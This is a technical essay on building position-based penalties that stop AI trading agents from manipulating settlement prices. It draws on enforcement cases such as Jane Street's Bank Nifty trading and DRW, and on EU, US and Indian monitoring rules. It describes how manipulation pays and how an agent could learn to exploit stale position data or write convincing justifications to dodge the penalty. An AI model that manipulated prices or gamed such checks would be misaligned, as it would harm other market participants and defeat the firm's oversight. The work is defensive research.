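Groups need to overlap because grouping bond futures only by country would have missed the links between Germany and France, and grouping them only by maturity would have missed the links between five-year and ten-year contracts. Searching from the firm's positions is the smallest search and fits the purpose best, but the firm must repeat it whenever it acquires an exposure to a new price.

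The firm can remove more links by setting a minimum dollar effect. It multiplies the estimated cross-impact by its exposure and by the largest order the agent could plausibly send, then ignores links where the result is below, say, $1,000. If the estimate is uncertain, the firm should use the high end of the plausible range. It also has to add up the small links before discarding them, since 300 positions that each gain $900 from the same push gain $270,000 in total.

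### Changing links and the cost of mistakes

Links between instruments change with liquidity. In the Eurex data, trading in the June contract on ten-year German bonds rose from about 26,000 contracts on 26 February 2020 to 144,000 on 2 March, as traders began moving out of the March contract. Stenfors and colleagues found the same broad pattern of links on both days, but their estimates for the June contracts were much less certain on 26 February. A firm should re-estimate its links around expiry dates and changes to credit ratings or indices.

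The firm should also estimate cross-impact separately for periods of stress. Morgan Stanley traded on a morning when investors feared that Greece would leave the euro, and a matrix estimated from a calm year might have been a poor guide to that morning. Stress periods are short, so these estimates will be noisy. The firm could use the larger of the calm and stressed values and test what happens if cross-impact doubles.

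In the bond-futures example, missing the link from A to B leaves the firm with a $50,000 gain from manipulation and no penalty. A false link instead leads to charges on harmless trades. Mistaken charges of $200 on each of 250 trades would also total $50,000, but the desk can see those charges and complain, whereas a missed link may go unnoticed.

That is a reason to accept some false links, but a false link can also cancel the effect of a real one. Suppose the firm's position in B counts as 3,000 contracts of A, and a false link to a third future counts as −2,500. The recorded exposure drops to 500, and most of the real incentive to push up A disappears from the data. A person should therefore review any estimated link before the firm lets it offset another exposure.

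## Setting the penalty and separating hedges from manipulation

The firm now knows whose positions to count, how much each price is worth to it, and roughly how far its orders move those prices. It can combine these into a rule that assigns a dollar figure to each order before the order goes out. The rule below is an illustration with made-up settings.

### An illustrative rule

When an agent proposes some orders, the position system predicts how far they would move each price $p$ and multiplies each move by the firm's settled exposure to that price. The sum is the predicted benefit:

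$$B = \sum_p H_p\,\widehat{\Delta p}$$

The firm charges the agent when the benefit exceeds an allowance $A$:

$$\text{charge} = \lambda\,\max(0,\;B - A)$$

For options near a strike or a barrier, the firm should replace the multiplication with a full revaluation, as in the Barclays example.

Suppose the closing-price contract has an allowance of $1,000 and $\lambda = 1$. Buying 20,000 shares should raise the price by 20 cents, so the predicted benefit is $20,000 and the charge is $19,000. The charge turns the bank's $18,000 profit into a $1,000 loss. Firm B buys for its fund and has no contract, so it pays no charge however much it buys.

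The allowance is roughly the largest profit from manipulation that the rule permits. Here the agent does best by buying 1,000 shares, which earns $1,000 on the contract, costs $5 and incurs no charge. One allowance has to cover all the firm's orders in a settlement window, because if each order had its own, the agent could avoid the charge by splitting its 20,000 shares into twenty orders.

In *Triggers and Targets*, Ledgerwood (2011) recommends that regulators screen trades first and collect a suspect's positions only afterwards, because it is expensive to find positions spread across subsidiaries and markets. A firm can save computing time by running its checks in the same sequence. If an order would barely move the price, the system can let it through without revaluing the firm's positions.

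### Why a charge smaller than the gain fails

Suppose the agent's reward includes the contract and the firm charges only a fraction $\lambda$ of the benefit, with no allowance. This replaces the exposure $H$ in the profit formula with $(1-\lambda)H$. The agent's best purchase shrinks by the same factor, and its profit after the penalty is $(1-\lambda)^2kH^2/2$.

| $\lambda$ | Agent's best purchase | Profit after the charge |
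|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 shares | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 shares | $12,500 |
| 0.8 | 20,000 shares | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 shares | $500 |
| 1 | None | $0 |

A partial charge makes the manipulation smaller, but training will still favour some manipulation. Errors in the inputs can have the same effect. If the system predicts only half of the true price move, or uses an outdated exposure figure that is half the current one, a nominal $\lambda$ of 1 works as 0.5. The firm could set $\lambda$ at 2 to be safe, but that would also double every mistaken charge.

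An agent whose reward leaves out the contract needs a much smaller penalty, which only has to exceed what the agent saves by trading in the settlement window instead of at some other time. But if managers choose agents by the firm's total profit, they will still tend to favor agents whose trades increase the contract's payoff.

### Charge or block

In live trading, if the bank takes a $19,000 charge from the share desk's budget, both that money and the $20,000 from the contract stay inside the bank. The desk is worse off, but the bank has still profited from a price that its agent pushed up. Paying an internal charge is also no legal defence. These problems don't matter in a simulator, where the charge only has to shape what the agent learns.

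In live trading, the firm should therefore set a hard limit on the predicted benefit. This limit also works better than the cap on price moves discussed earlier, because that cap still let profit grow with the firm's exposure. If the firm blocks any purchase with a predicted benefit above $5,000, the agent can buy up to 5,000 shares when the exposure is 100,000, but only 500 when it is 1,000,000. The profit does not exceed $5,000 in either case.

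Bad data does more harm under a hard limit than under a penalty, because a wrong exposure figure can block a client order instead of just producing a mistaken penalty. A reasonable compromise is to train the agent with the penalty, then in live trading slow down or review orders that would put exposure between the allowance and the limit, and block those that would push it over the limit.

### Hedges and the sign of the benefit

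The rule's most useful property is that it usually doesn't penalize hedges. If a firm loses money when the price rises, it hedges by buying, which pushes the price up and causes a loss on the position it is hedging. If it gains when the price rises, it hedges by selling, which pushes the price down and also causes a loss on that position. The firm's benefit from moving the price is therefore negative when it opens a hedge, so the penalty is zero.

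Closing a hedge is harder, because the order then goes the other way:

| Situation | Exposure to the closing price | Order | Predicted benefit | Is a charge right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer has sold calls and buys shares to hedge | Negative | Buy | Negative | No |
| Same dealer sells those shares as the calls expire | Negative | Sell | Positive | Not if the shares sell at the settlement price |
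| Index arbitrageur sells options and buys shares | Negative | Buy | Negative | No |
| Same arbitrageur sells the shares at expiry | Negative | Sell | Positive | Only on options that the shares didn't match |
| Client buys at the close while the bank holds the closing-price contract | Positive | Buy | Positive | Only on the avoidable part |
| Firm sells a large holding and has no contracts | None | Sell | Zero | No |
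| Firm sells a large holding on the day its puts expire | Negative | Sell | Positive | Usually |

At expiry, the dealer has sold calls on 100,000 shares and holds 100,000 shares against them. It no longer needs the shares once the calls settle on the closing price. If it sells them in a closing auction, where all trades happen at the closing price, and pushes that price down by $1, it pays $100,000 less on the calls but receives $100,000 less for the shares. It gains nothing, yet the rule as written predicts a benefit of $100,000. The firm can fix this by counting shares that it is selling at the closing price as exposure to that price, so that the two exposures cancel.

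If the dealer instead sells the same shares in the minutes before the auction, it receives about $49.50 on average while the calls settle at $49.00. If the price then recovers, the dealer has made $50,000 from its own price impact. A charge is appropriate in this case, and the dealer can avoid it at little cost by selling in the auction.

The index arbitrageur's case is similar. If its options settle on a half-hour average, it can sell its shares evenly over that half-hour and receive about the price on which the options settle. A penalty makes sense only if it has sold far more of the index through options than it holds in shares, because it then profits from a lower settlement price on the excess, with no loss on shares to offset that profit.

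The client order is different because somebody outside the bank chose the direction. If the client insists on buying 100,000 shares at the close, the bank's contract will gain value no matter how the agent trades, so charging the agent for the whole gain would be pointless. The firm could instead estimate how far a standard execution program with no information about the bank's positions would have moved the price. If that program would have raised the close by 60 cents and the agent raised it by $1, the charge should apply to the extra 40 cents, or $40,000. The other $60,000 comes from a conflict of interest between the bank and its client, which a penalty on the agent can't resolve.

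A firm that sells a large holding without any linked contracts only hurts itself by pushing the price down. But suppose it owns a million shares and has cash-settled puts on another million, well in the money, that expire at today's close. Selling 100,000 shares in the last half-hour before the close lowers the price by $1 and brings in $1 million on the puts. The remaining shares lose $900,000 on paper but recover if the price does. The firm may well have a good reason to sell, but it seldom needs to do so in that half-hour, and a penalty gives its trading agent a reason to wait until tomorrow.

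The sign can distinguish between firms even when their agents trade identically. A dealer that has bought calls and puts at one strike hedges by selling whenever the price rises and buying whenever it falls, even though it loses money if the price stays still. The seller of those options might trade the same way to hold the price at the strike, as in the earlier example. Revaluing the options shows which firm gains from a still price and which loses.

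### The afternoon of 17 January 2024

The rule handles the second phase of the Bank Nifty case, the afternoon's selling, fairly well. By 11:47 the Jane Street group was short ₹39,426 crore of the index through options. Even if the firm counts the ₹4,370 crore of shares and futures it bought that morning as a matching hedge, a short position of about ₹35,000 crore remains. Each 0.1% fall that the afternoon's sales caused in the index was therefore worth about ₹35 crore to the group.

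The group lost ₹61.6 crore on shares and futures that day. On these figures, the unmatched options would have covered the whole loss if the group's sales lowered the index by about 80 points, or less than 0.2%. Jane Street and SEBI still dispute whether the sales had that effect, but a rule applied in advance requires only a prediction of price impact. With any plausible estimate, the predicted benefit of selling ₹5,372 crore of shares and futures would have been far above a normal allowance.

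The timing is also hard to reconcile with an arbitrageur closing a matched position, who would sell the shares during the last half-hour, when the options settle. According to SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*, the selling began at 11:49, and the short option position kept growing, to ₹46,621 crore at about 13:53. The group was removing its hedge while adding to the position the hedge was supposed to cover.

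A rule that applies only during the settlement window would have taken effect after most of the profit had been made. SEBI estimates the profit on that day's expiring options at ₹662 crore, of which only about a quarter arose after 14:15.

### The morning

The rule fails in the morning. Jane Street started the day short ₹7,311 crore through options. The index rose by 1.3% in the first eight minutes, which would have cost that position about ₹95 crore. Because the position was short, the predicted benefit of buying bank shares was negative, and the charge would have been zero.

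SEBI alleges that the purchases paid off instead by improving the prices at which the group sold another ₹32,115 crore of the index. Ledgerwood compares this kind of sequence to a pool hustle, in which the hustler loses a few games to attract a bigger bet. He points out that in a manipulation the loss may come before, during or after the gain.

To cover the morning, the rule has to include the contracts that the firm trades while its own orders are affecting the price:

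$$B = H_T\,\Delta p_T + \sum_t s_t\,\Delta p_t$$

Here $H_T$ is the exposure the firm will still have at settlement, $s_t$ is the linked exposure it sells at time $t$ (negative if it buys), and each $\Delta p$ is the effect of the firm's earlier orders on the price at that time. The group gained about ₹32 crore on its sales for every 0.1% that the morning's purchases raised the price of the index in the options market. The formula excludes the ₹95 crore loss on the old position, because that loss disappears if the price falls back before settlement. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't let an agent use a negative benefit from the morning to offset a benefit in the afternoon.

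$s_t$ is hard to calculate because it lies in the future. A firm could simulate its agents forward from each proposed order, but this requires a good model of every desk. A running record is simpler. The position system estimates how far the firm's own orders have moved each price, reduces that estimate as the price impact fades, and computes the extra benefit whenever any desk trades a linked contract at a displaced price. If one agent controls both trades, reinforcement learning can attribute the later charge to the earlier purchase. If two agents make the trades, the firm has to divide the charge between them.

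A penalty based on a record like this could easily fall on honest index arbitrage, which involves the same trades. So the firm must estimate how much its purchases changed the price of the options it sold. The change in the index is a poor substitute for that estimate, as the Bank Nifty data illustrates.

For a call and a put with the same strike, the strike plus the call's price minus the put's price gives the level of the index that the options imply. SEBI's order lists option prices for the first minutes of trading, and those with a strike of 47,000 give:

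| End of minute | Call | Put | Index implied by the options | Actual index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:15 | 479.90 | 144.90 | 47,335 | 46,814 | 521 |
| 09:17 | 302.70 | 193.30 | 47,109 | 47,015 | 95 |
| 09:20 | 347.90 | 111.00 | 47,237 | 47,144 | 93 |
| 09:22 | 308.05 | 121.55 | 47,187 | 47,177 | 10 |

These figures give Jane Street's account some support. The gap was large at the start, as *More than arb*, a Risk.net article, also reports, and an arbitrageur would have traded on it. The call became cheaper over these minutes, although SEBI alleges that the purchases made calls expensive. The call might have fallen even further without the purchases, but a rule that measured the firm's benefit by the rise in the index would have overstated that benefit.

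The gap doesn't explain the rest of the morning. By 09:22 it had nearly closed, and the group had built ₹8,751 crore of its new short position. It added more than ₹23,000 crore over the next two and a half hours. The table of prices doesn't cover that period, so the gap may have reopened. But even if the group had earned the full opening gap of about 1.1% on every share and future it bought that morning, it would have made only about ₹48 crore, against a net profit of ₹673 crore for the day. The article's source says that Jane Street ran parallel strategies, which would fit the group combining some arbitrage with a much larger bet on a fall that morning.

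### A benefit without an artificial price: DRW

A predicted benefit doesn't show that a price is artificial. The CFTC learned this in a case against Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, over a future on three-month interest-rate swaps. DRW held the future and bid for more during the period that set the contract's daily settlement price. The bids counted towards that price even when nobody accepted them, so higher bids increased the daily payments on the contracts DRW already held.

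The illustrative rule would have penalized DRW for every one of those bids. Goelman writes in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Manipulation* that Wilson admitted trying to move the price and succeeded. The CFTC still lost, with Judge Richard Sullivan ruling in November 2018 that the agency had "failed to prove that Defendants intended to cause artificial prices" and had no coherent theory of why the price was artificial (Brooks and Pease, 2019, *A Closer Look At CFTC's Loss In Market Manipulation Case*).

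DRW said that the contract was worth more than the market price and that it would have been happy to buy at its bids. Suppose a contract settles at 100 and a firm has good grounds to value it at 102. If the firm bids 101 and someone sells to it, the firm expects to gain 1 on the purchase alone. Its existing contracts gain as well, but the bid would have made sense without them. The bank that buys shares at $50.10, expecting them to fall back to $50.00, expects to lose $0.10 a share on the purchase, which makes sense only because of the bank's other positions.

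The law firm Skadden (2018) similarly reports that the judge rejected the theory that trading with the intent to influence a price is illegitimate in itself, and held that trading with a legitimate economic rationale can't be the basis for liability. But Skadden also notes that the ruling contradicts several CFTC settlements with financial institutions, in which the agency treated trades meant to affect a settlement price as attempted manipulation even if they also served as hedges.

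A firm therefore can't treat the DRW ruling as a safe harbour. The CFTC's chairman stressed that the case was brought under the agency's powers from before the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2011 the CFTC adopted an additional rule based on fraud, and Ledgerwood explains that under such rules a regulator doesn't have to prove that a manipulation succeeded. DRW might still have won under that rule, since the judge also found its trading legitimate, but the absence of an artificial price would have been a weaker defence.

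### Evidence of an independent reason

Ledgerwood thinks the trigger, the target and the link between them can be established mechanically, which leaves intent as the main question of fact. To judge a human trader's intent, investigators look at messages such as those from the Goldman and Barclays traders. A learning agent leaves no such messages unless it writes some, and its developers may not know why it bought.

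A firm can check whether an order has a reason independent of the linked exposure. A time-stamped client order, a hedging instruction from the derivatives desk or a valuation like DRW's would count. The record of that reason should predate the order and come from someone other than the agent, or training may favour agents that produce convincing reasons. A valuation from the desk that profits from the contract deserves more suspicion than one from a separate team.

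A reason may explain only part of an order's size or timing, so the firm should reduce the charge only for the part it explains. For example, an instruction to buy 20,000 shares by the close doesn't explain a purchase of 60,000. Nor does it explain why the agent bought everything in the last minute when it had all day.

A developer can also test an agent in a way that a court can't test a person. If the agent can observe the firm's holdings, the developer can give it the same market data twice, once with the true holdings and once with their sign reversed. An agent that buys in one case and sells in the other is responding to the holdings. This doesn't prove manipulation, because a hedger should respond too. The direction of the response helps distinguish them, since a hedger sells when the firm is long and buys when it is short, while a manipulator does the opposite.

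If an information barrier hides the holdings from the agent, this comparison will show no difference, even when the agent has learned in training to favour one side. The developer then has to train separate copies of the agent with positive, negative and zero holdings and compare their behaviour near settlement. This is slower, and random differences between training runs can obscure the result.

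### Testing the scopes against each other

The obvious experiment is to train the same agent several times, changing only the scope of the penalty. The market, the random seeds and the reward stay the same, while the penalty widens through the five scopes, from one order book to the whole firm. Some details would make the difference between a useful result and a misleading one:

- The reward should include the firm's total profit. Without a motive to manipulate, the agent might behave well under every scope.
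- The linked contract should move around. In some runs the agent's own account holds it, in others a different desk or a sister company does, and in some runs nobody does.
- The researchers should tune each penalty until it costs an honest trader the same amount. Otherwise the harshest penalty may look like the best scope.
- The measure of success should be the distortion of the benchmark and the firm's gain from it, and not, as in Byrd's experiment, a score from the recogniser used in training.

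If the penalty doesn't cover the contract, it is calculated from an exposure of zero, so the illustrative rule charges nothing. The agent will probably learn to buy up to 100,000 shares, as it would with no penalty. A penalty based only on order patterns would do better in the narrow scopes, and it would be useful to know how much better.

Testing the rule on known cases takes less work. The developer feeds the historical orders and positions into the rule and checks when it would have reacted. The current-position rule should react to the afternoon trades in the Bank Nifty case but not the morning ones. It should react to the Goldman bond purchases only if it covers both desks, and to the Barclays gold order only if it revalues the option. The set should also include DRW, where the court found no manipulation. A replay can't show how an agent would adapt to the rule, and known cases are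 a biased sample because they are the ones regulators noticed.

The false-alarm rate has to be measured over many ordinary days, because manipulation is rare and even a low rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the firm scores 100,000 groups of orders a year and 20 of them are manipulative. A rule that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about 100 false alarms, more than five for every true one. This is tolerable if an alarm triggers a small charge or a short delay, but much less so if it triggers a hard limit. Missed cases are better measured by the amount of money involved than by their count, since one missed exposure of 1,000,000 matters more than a hundred missed exposures of 1,000.

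### What simulators can support

An experiment on scopes needs a market with several instruments, an agent that can hold all of them, and a way to replay the same day without the agent's orders. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with most of these features. Each asset has its own order book, and an agent can send orders to many books at once. Researchers can also run a market twice with the same random seed and change only one thing, which lets them find the price without the agent's orders, as the penalty formula requires.

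One run simulating an hour of real trading took about 12 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 runs for each combination of five scopes and three kinds of holdings would take about 50 hours, though training an agent could easily need far more runs.

The paper doesn't include derivatives or a test of manipulation. A contract that settles in cash on a closing price would be easy to add, because researchers can calculate its payout after the run, as the Michigan team did with its benchmark. That would be enough to simulate the afternoon trading in the Bank Nifty case. Simulating the morning trading would take much more work, because it requires an options market whose prices respond to trades in the shares. The simulator also follows a Chinese rule against reselling shares on the day of purchase, so reproducing a buy-and-sell sequence like Jane Street's would require changing the rule or giving the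 trader shares at the start.

The links between assets are also a weak point. In a demonstration with 20 assets, some prices moved together and others in opposite directions, but Zhong and colleagues didn't try to match real correlations. Matching them also wouldn't be enough, because an experiment on manipulation depends on cross-impact, the effect of trading one asset on the price of another.

A subtler problem is that the special agents that keep the simulator realistic may undo a manipulator's effect on the price. At regular intervals, they compare the simulated order book with the historical one and place orders to close the difference. Zhong and colleagues add noise to the historical target when someone intervenes in the market, and more noise for larger interventions, but noise alone doesn't move the target in the manipulator's direction. In their demonstration of a price shock, they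 centred the target on the order book after the shock. That assumes the shock persists, whereas an experiment on manipulation should measure how long the effect lasts. Researchers would probably have to switch off the correction once the trading agent starts trading and rely on the other simulated traders to respond.

Comparing penalty scopes requires an experiment with both a penalty and a manipulator that has outside holdings. The Michigan simulations had only the outside holdings, Byrd's had only the penalty, and Tsaknaki and colleagues had neither. Neither these experiments nor the EvoMarket paper compares the same agent under penalties of different scope, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere. Until one is found, the case for firm-wide scope rests on arithmetic and enforcement cases. We can't tell from these experiments how much manipulation each step in widening the penalty from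 one order book to the whole firm would prevent.

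## Late and missing position data

The penalty rule multiplies a predicted price move by the firm's exposure at the moment the agent sends an order. A position system usually has only an earlier figure, perhaps from a second ago or from yesterday evening, and other desks may have traded since.

### From trade to firm-wide record

Suppose the bank's derivatives desk agrees a closing-price contract with a client 20 minutes before the market closes at 16:00. The contract might reach the group's records like this (the times are invented):

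| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 15:40 | The trader and the client agree the terms by phone |
| 15:48 | An assistant enters the contract in the desk's system |
| 15:50 | The next scheduled valuation calculates its exposure |
| 15:51 | The company's position system adds the exposure to its total |
| 02:00 | An overnight run adds the company's total to the group's |

If an agent in the same company buys shares at 15:45, the penalty leaves out the contract even though the penalty covers the derivatives desk. If the agent belongs to a sister company, the penalty leaves out the contract until the next day.

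Exchange trades usually take less time to record because the venue confirms them electronically. Privately negotiated contracts depend on people typing in the terms, and an unusual contract may also need a new valuation formula. Time zones add hours to the delay. When New York closes at 16:00 in summer, a file that the Singapore office produced at 17:00 local time is already 11 hours old, though it may still be correct if nobody in Singapore has traded since.

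Exchanges have similar delays. When NSE finds that a trader is too far short in index options, it asks India's share depositories what shares the trader holds, since those holdings can justify a larger short position. The depositories supply the data the next day, after the trades have settled.

If a hedge reaches the position system later than the position it covers, the firm-wide total is misleading as well as out of date. Suppose the bank buys one closing-price contract and immediately sells an identical one, so its exposure is zero. If the sale takes ten minutes longer than the purchase to reach the system, the record shows an exposure of 100,000 for those ten minutes, and the agent is penalized for harmless purchases. The system can avoid this by adding up every desk's positions as of the same moment, but then it has to wait for the slowest desk's data.

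Trading agents are much faster than any of this. An agent that decides every ten milliseconds makes 30,000 decisions in five minutes.

### How wrong an old record can be

The age of a record matters only if the exposure has changed. Let $\tau$ be the delay and $R$ the fastest rate at which the exposure $H$ can change in either direction. Adding up the changes since the last record gives

$$|H(t)-H(t-\tau)| = \left|\int_{t-\tau}^{t} H'(s)\,ds\right| \le R\tau.$$

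The largest possible error is therefore $R\tau$, the maximum rate of change times the delay. If several desks report with different delays, the firm calculates $R\tau$ for each desk and adds the results.

According to SEBI, Jane Street's short option position in Bank Nifty grew by ₹8,751 crore in eight minutes, or about ₹1,094 crore a minute. At that rate, a record five minutes old would be wrong by about ₹5,500 crore. Over the whole morning, the position grew by about ₹211 crore a minute, which would give an error of about ₹1,060 crore. A firm that took $R$ from the morning's average would have underestimated the error at the opening by a factor of five. The higher rate is itself an average over eight minutes, so the position may well have grown faster in a single minute.

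A firm can enforce $R$ by capping how much exposure each desk may add per minute, which is better than guessing $R$ from past trading. The cap makes each desk lose some business on its busiest days.

The bound has two gaps in practice. The first is that option delta can change even when nobody trades. With 30 minutes left, the 1,000 index calls from the earlier example are equivalent to about 4,000 units of the index when it is at 4,990 and 96,000 when it is at 5,010. Even with a perfect feed of trades, a valuation that was five minutes old would miss that change. Storing valuations in advance for many index levels, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

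The other gap comes from large negotiated contracts, which add their whole exposure in an instant. The firm then needs a separate term:

$$E = R\tau + J,$$

where $J$ is the most exposure that contracts still waiting for entry could add. The bank can keep $J$ small by making traders enter any large contract before they confirm it to the client.

### Computing the penalty over a range

If the recorded exposure is $\hat H$, the true exposure lies between $\hat H - E$ and $\hat H + E$. The firm can compute the charge at both ends of this range. Suppose the derivatives desk can change its exposure by at most 10,000 a minute and its record is five minutes old, so $E$ is 50,000. As before, trading 20,000 shares moves the price by 20 cents, the allowance is $1,000 and $\lambda$ is 1.

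| Recorded exposure | Possible exposure | Charge for buying 20,000 shares | Charge for selling 20,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 to 150,000 | $9,000 to $29,000 | $0 |
| 20,000 | −30,000 to 70,000 | $0 to $13,000 | $0 to $5,000 |
| 0 | −50,000 to 50,000 | $0 to $9,000 | $0 to $9,000 |

The firm knows which direction to discourage in the first row, where only the amount is uncertain, but not in the other two. The rule normally uses the sign of the exposure to avoid penalizing hedges, which is impossible when the range includes both signs.

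The firm only needs to check the two ends of the range for simple contracts, whose value changes in proportion to the price. With options near a strike or barrier, it has to revalue several possible portfolios within the range, because the highest charge may fall between the ends.

Charging the top of the range is the safest choice against manipulation, but it also penalizes honest trades when position data is late. Suppose the derivatives desk holds nothing today, and the agent has a good reason to buy 100,000 shares near the close. Price impact costs $50,000, and if the position record is five minutes old, the worst-case charge adds $49,000.

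The same arithmetic tells the firm how fast its data needs to be. When the recorded exposure is zero, the allowance covers the error if

$$\tau \le \frac{A}{R\,|\Delta p|}.$$

The longest tolerable delay is six seconds for a purchase of 100,000 shares, which moves the price by $1, and 30 seconds for a purchase of 20,000 shares. So a firm that trades in small amounts could use a fairly slow position system, while one that moves prices a lot needs a fast system or a larger allowance.

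### Responses in live trading

A worst-case charge is only one way to deal with old data. The main options are:

| Response | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running estimate | Removes most of the delay for exchange trades | Needs a connection to every desk, and still misses contracts nobody has entered |
| Worst-case charge | Covers whatever the estimate misses | Honest orders pay for slow data |
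| Tighter limits near settlement | Protects the minutes when manipulation pays most | Blocks some client orders and hedges |
| Charge after the event | Uses complete records | The price has already moved |
| Halt when a feed fails | Stops trading on unknown positions | Can leave a hedge half finished |

A running estimate starts from the firm's last checked total. The position system then adds the exposure of each fill (a completed trade or part of one) as the venue reports it. One missed fill leaves the estimate wrong until the next check. If the 15:00 total arrives at 15:05, the system has to keep the fills since 15:00 but drop the earlier ones, or it will count those earlier trades twice.

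Orders that haven't traded yet also matter, because they may trade before the next update. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, requires investment firms to include every order in their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. Similarly, a position system could treat waiting orders as filled whenever this widens the range of possible exposures.

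Near a settlement window, the firm can tighten the agent's limit on predicted benefit, say from $5,000 to $1,000. It can also ban other desks from adding linked contracts for the last ten minutes, which makes $R$ almost zero and lets the slower records catch up. The ban would be reasonable for bespoke contracts, which few clients need at 15:55, but bad for a dealer whose options are about to expire, since the dealer may need to hedge in those minutes.

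A broken feed can be hard to recognise, which makes it difficult to rely on halting trading, even if that seems the safest response. If the derivatives desk sends no trades for ten minutes, the feed may have failed or the desk may have made no trades. The desk's system should therefore send a regular signal even when it has nothing to report, and number its messages so that missing ones can be detected.

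A halt can also do damage. Suppose the agent has sold 60,000 of the 100,000 shares it needs to sell to hedge the bank's contract when the feed fails. If it stops, the bank remains exposed on 40,000 shares and loses $40,000 if the price falls by $1. The EU standard requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, but also to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. In exceptional cases, a firm can release an order that its controls have blocked, after the risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. The same procedure would let someone finish the hedge.

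The running estimate seems the best starting point for most firms, with a worst-case charge for any remaining uncertainty. If the range becomes so wide that the charge would stop nearly every order, the firm should send orders to a person for review.

### Complete records in training

Training is easier because the firm can wait for late position data. By the next morning, the derivatives desk has entered its contracts, the overnight run has combined the companies' positions, and someone has corrected the obvious mistakes. The firm can then calculate the correct penalty for each of the previous day's orders and train the agent on those penalties.

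The firm needs to record two times for every position: when the trade happened and when the record reached the position system. The first lets the firm calculate the correct penalty. The second lets it replay the day with the data the live system had at each moment, including the gaps. A database that overwrites old entries with corrections loses the arrival times, and any test on that database will make the live system look better than it was.

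Training should include realistic delays in the controls the agent will face in live trading. Otherwise the agent may rely on a hedging trade that the live system will block because its data is older. But the penalty should be calculated from the complete records, because if it also uses old data, the agent can learn to exploit the delay. For instance, an agent that trades both shares and linked contracts could buy the contracts just after an update, push up the share price and sell the contracts before the next update. Random update times make this harder, which is an advantage of NSE's random snapshots.

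### How late penalties weaken learning

An agent that learns while it trades may receive the penalty long after the order. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay, so a late penalty counts for less.

Suppose the agent makes one decision per second with a discount factor of 0.999. A penalty that arrives five minutes late, or after 300 steps, counts for 74% of its amount. In the closing-price example, the $19,000 charge is discounted to about $14,100. If the $18,000 net gain enters the reward at once, the manipulation appears about $3,900 better than doing nothing, and training will favour it. With an immediate charge, the agent would have lost $1,000.

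The firm could enlarge the charge to offset the discount, but only if it knows how long the delay will be. Raising the discount factor to 1 keeps the charge at full size, but random gains and losses during the delay still make its cause hard to identify. If each of the 300 decisions in between adds an independent random gain or loss with a standard deviation of $1,000, their total has a standard deviation of about $17,300, almost as large as the charge. The agent therefore needs many more examples to learn which decision caused the charge.

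The way developers divide training into episodes can also cause a problem. If each episode ends at the market's close and the penalty arrives overnight, the agent never receives it, however large it is.

A firm that trains from stored data can solve all these problems by holding the day's decisions until the position records are complete, then subtracting each charge from the reward for the order that caused it. The agent learns a day late, which seems a small drawback for a manipulation penalty. An agent that has to adapt within minutes can't wait that long. Its developers could let it adjust how it splits up orders during the day, but keep everything that affects its behaviour near settlement fixed until the overnight update.

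### Alert times in Europe and the United States

The EU standard sets separate deadlines for alerts about disorderly trading and market manipulation. Firms must monitor algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading, including across markets and products, and alerts must follow within five seconds of the event. Alerts about market manipulation are due by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work.

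The longer deadline makes sense for surveillance, because a purchase may look suspicious only after the contract settles. Under the standard, firms should also check suspicious trades against their other relevant trading during the investigation. That check would include the closing-price contract, though probably after it had paid out.

Another article comes closer to what a penalty needs by requiring a firm to be able to calculate its outstanding exposure, and that of its traders and clients, in real time. The firm must also reconcile its own logs with data from venues, brokers and clearing members, and do so in real time when they supply the data that way. These duties concern market and credit risk. They apply to the investment firm, so a group with several companies would still have to combine the results to find its exposure to one price.

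The deadlines have been stable. Better Regulation's *Article 13 Automated surveillance system to detect market manipulation* lists no known changes to the version of the EU article that has applied since January 2018. The UK's version of the standard had the same deadlines in February 2026.

Supervisors have recently changed how they interpret the EU rules. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they replace a data feed, change an alert trigger or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change. The briefing isn't binding, but its list covers almost everything a firm would do to maintain a position-based penalty. For example, a faster feed from the derivatives desk could change which orders the system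 blocks, so it warrants a new test.

Not all firms meet the existing standard. CMS's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a law firm's summary of an FCA review of trading firms, reports that most firms understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly, even after allowing for differences in their size and complexity.

In the United States, the SEC's market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give clients access to one. These broker-dealers must have controls that stop orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, and their surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The rule requires faster reporting to staff than the EU's does, but it sets no deadline for comparing those trades with the firm's derivatives.

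### SEBI's intraday limits

India tightened its monitoring in 2025. In February, SEBI proposed intraday limits on index options of ₹1,000 crore net and ₹2,500 crore gross, measured by delta. From April, SEBI had exchanges monitor the existing limits during the day, at first without penalties. In May, it set end-of-day limits of ₹1,500 crore net and ₹10,000 crore gross but no specific intraday limit.

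Exchanges then found some traders building outsized positions during the day on expiry days. SEBI's *Framework for Intraday Position Limits Monitoring for Equity Index Derivatives* (2025), issued in September, set the intraday net limit at ₹5,000 crore, five times the February proposal. The gross limit is ₹10,000 crore, applied separately to positions that gain when the index rises and to those that gain when it falls. Both limits apply to each trader in each index and took effect on 1 October 2025.

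Exchanges take at least four random snapshots each day, one of them between 14:45 and 15:30. When a snapshot before 14:45 shows an excess, the exchange records a provisional breach only if a second snapshot, taken after the 15-minute grace period, also shows one. In July 2026, NSE added a fifth snapshot, which it can take until 15:40, once the new closing auction has set the index price.

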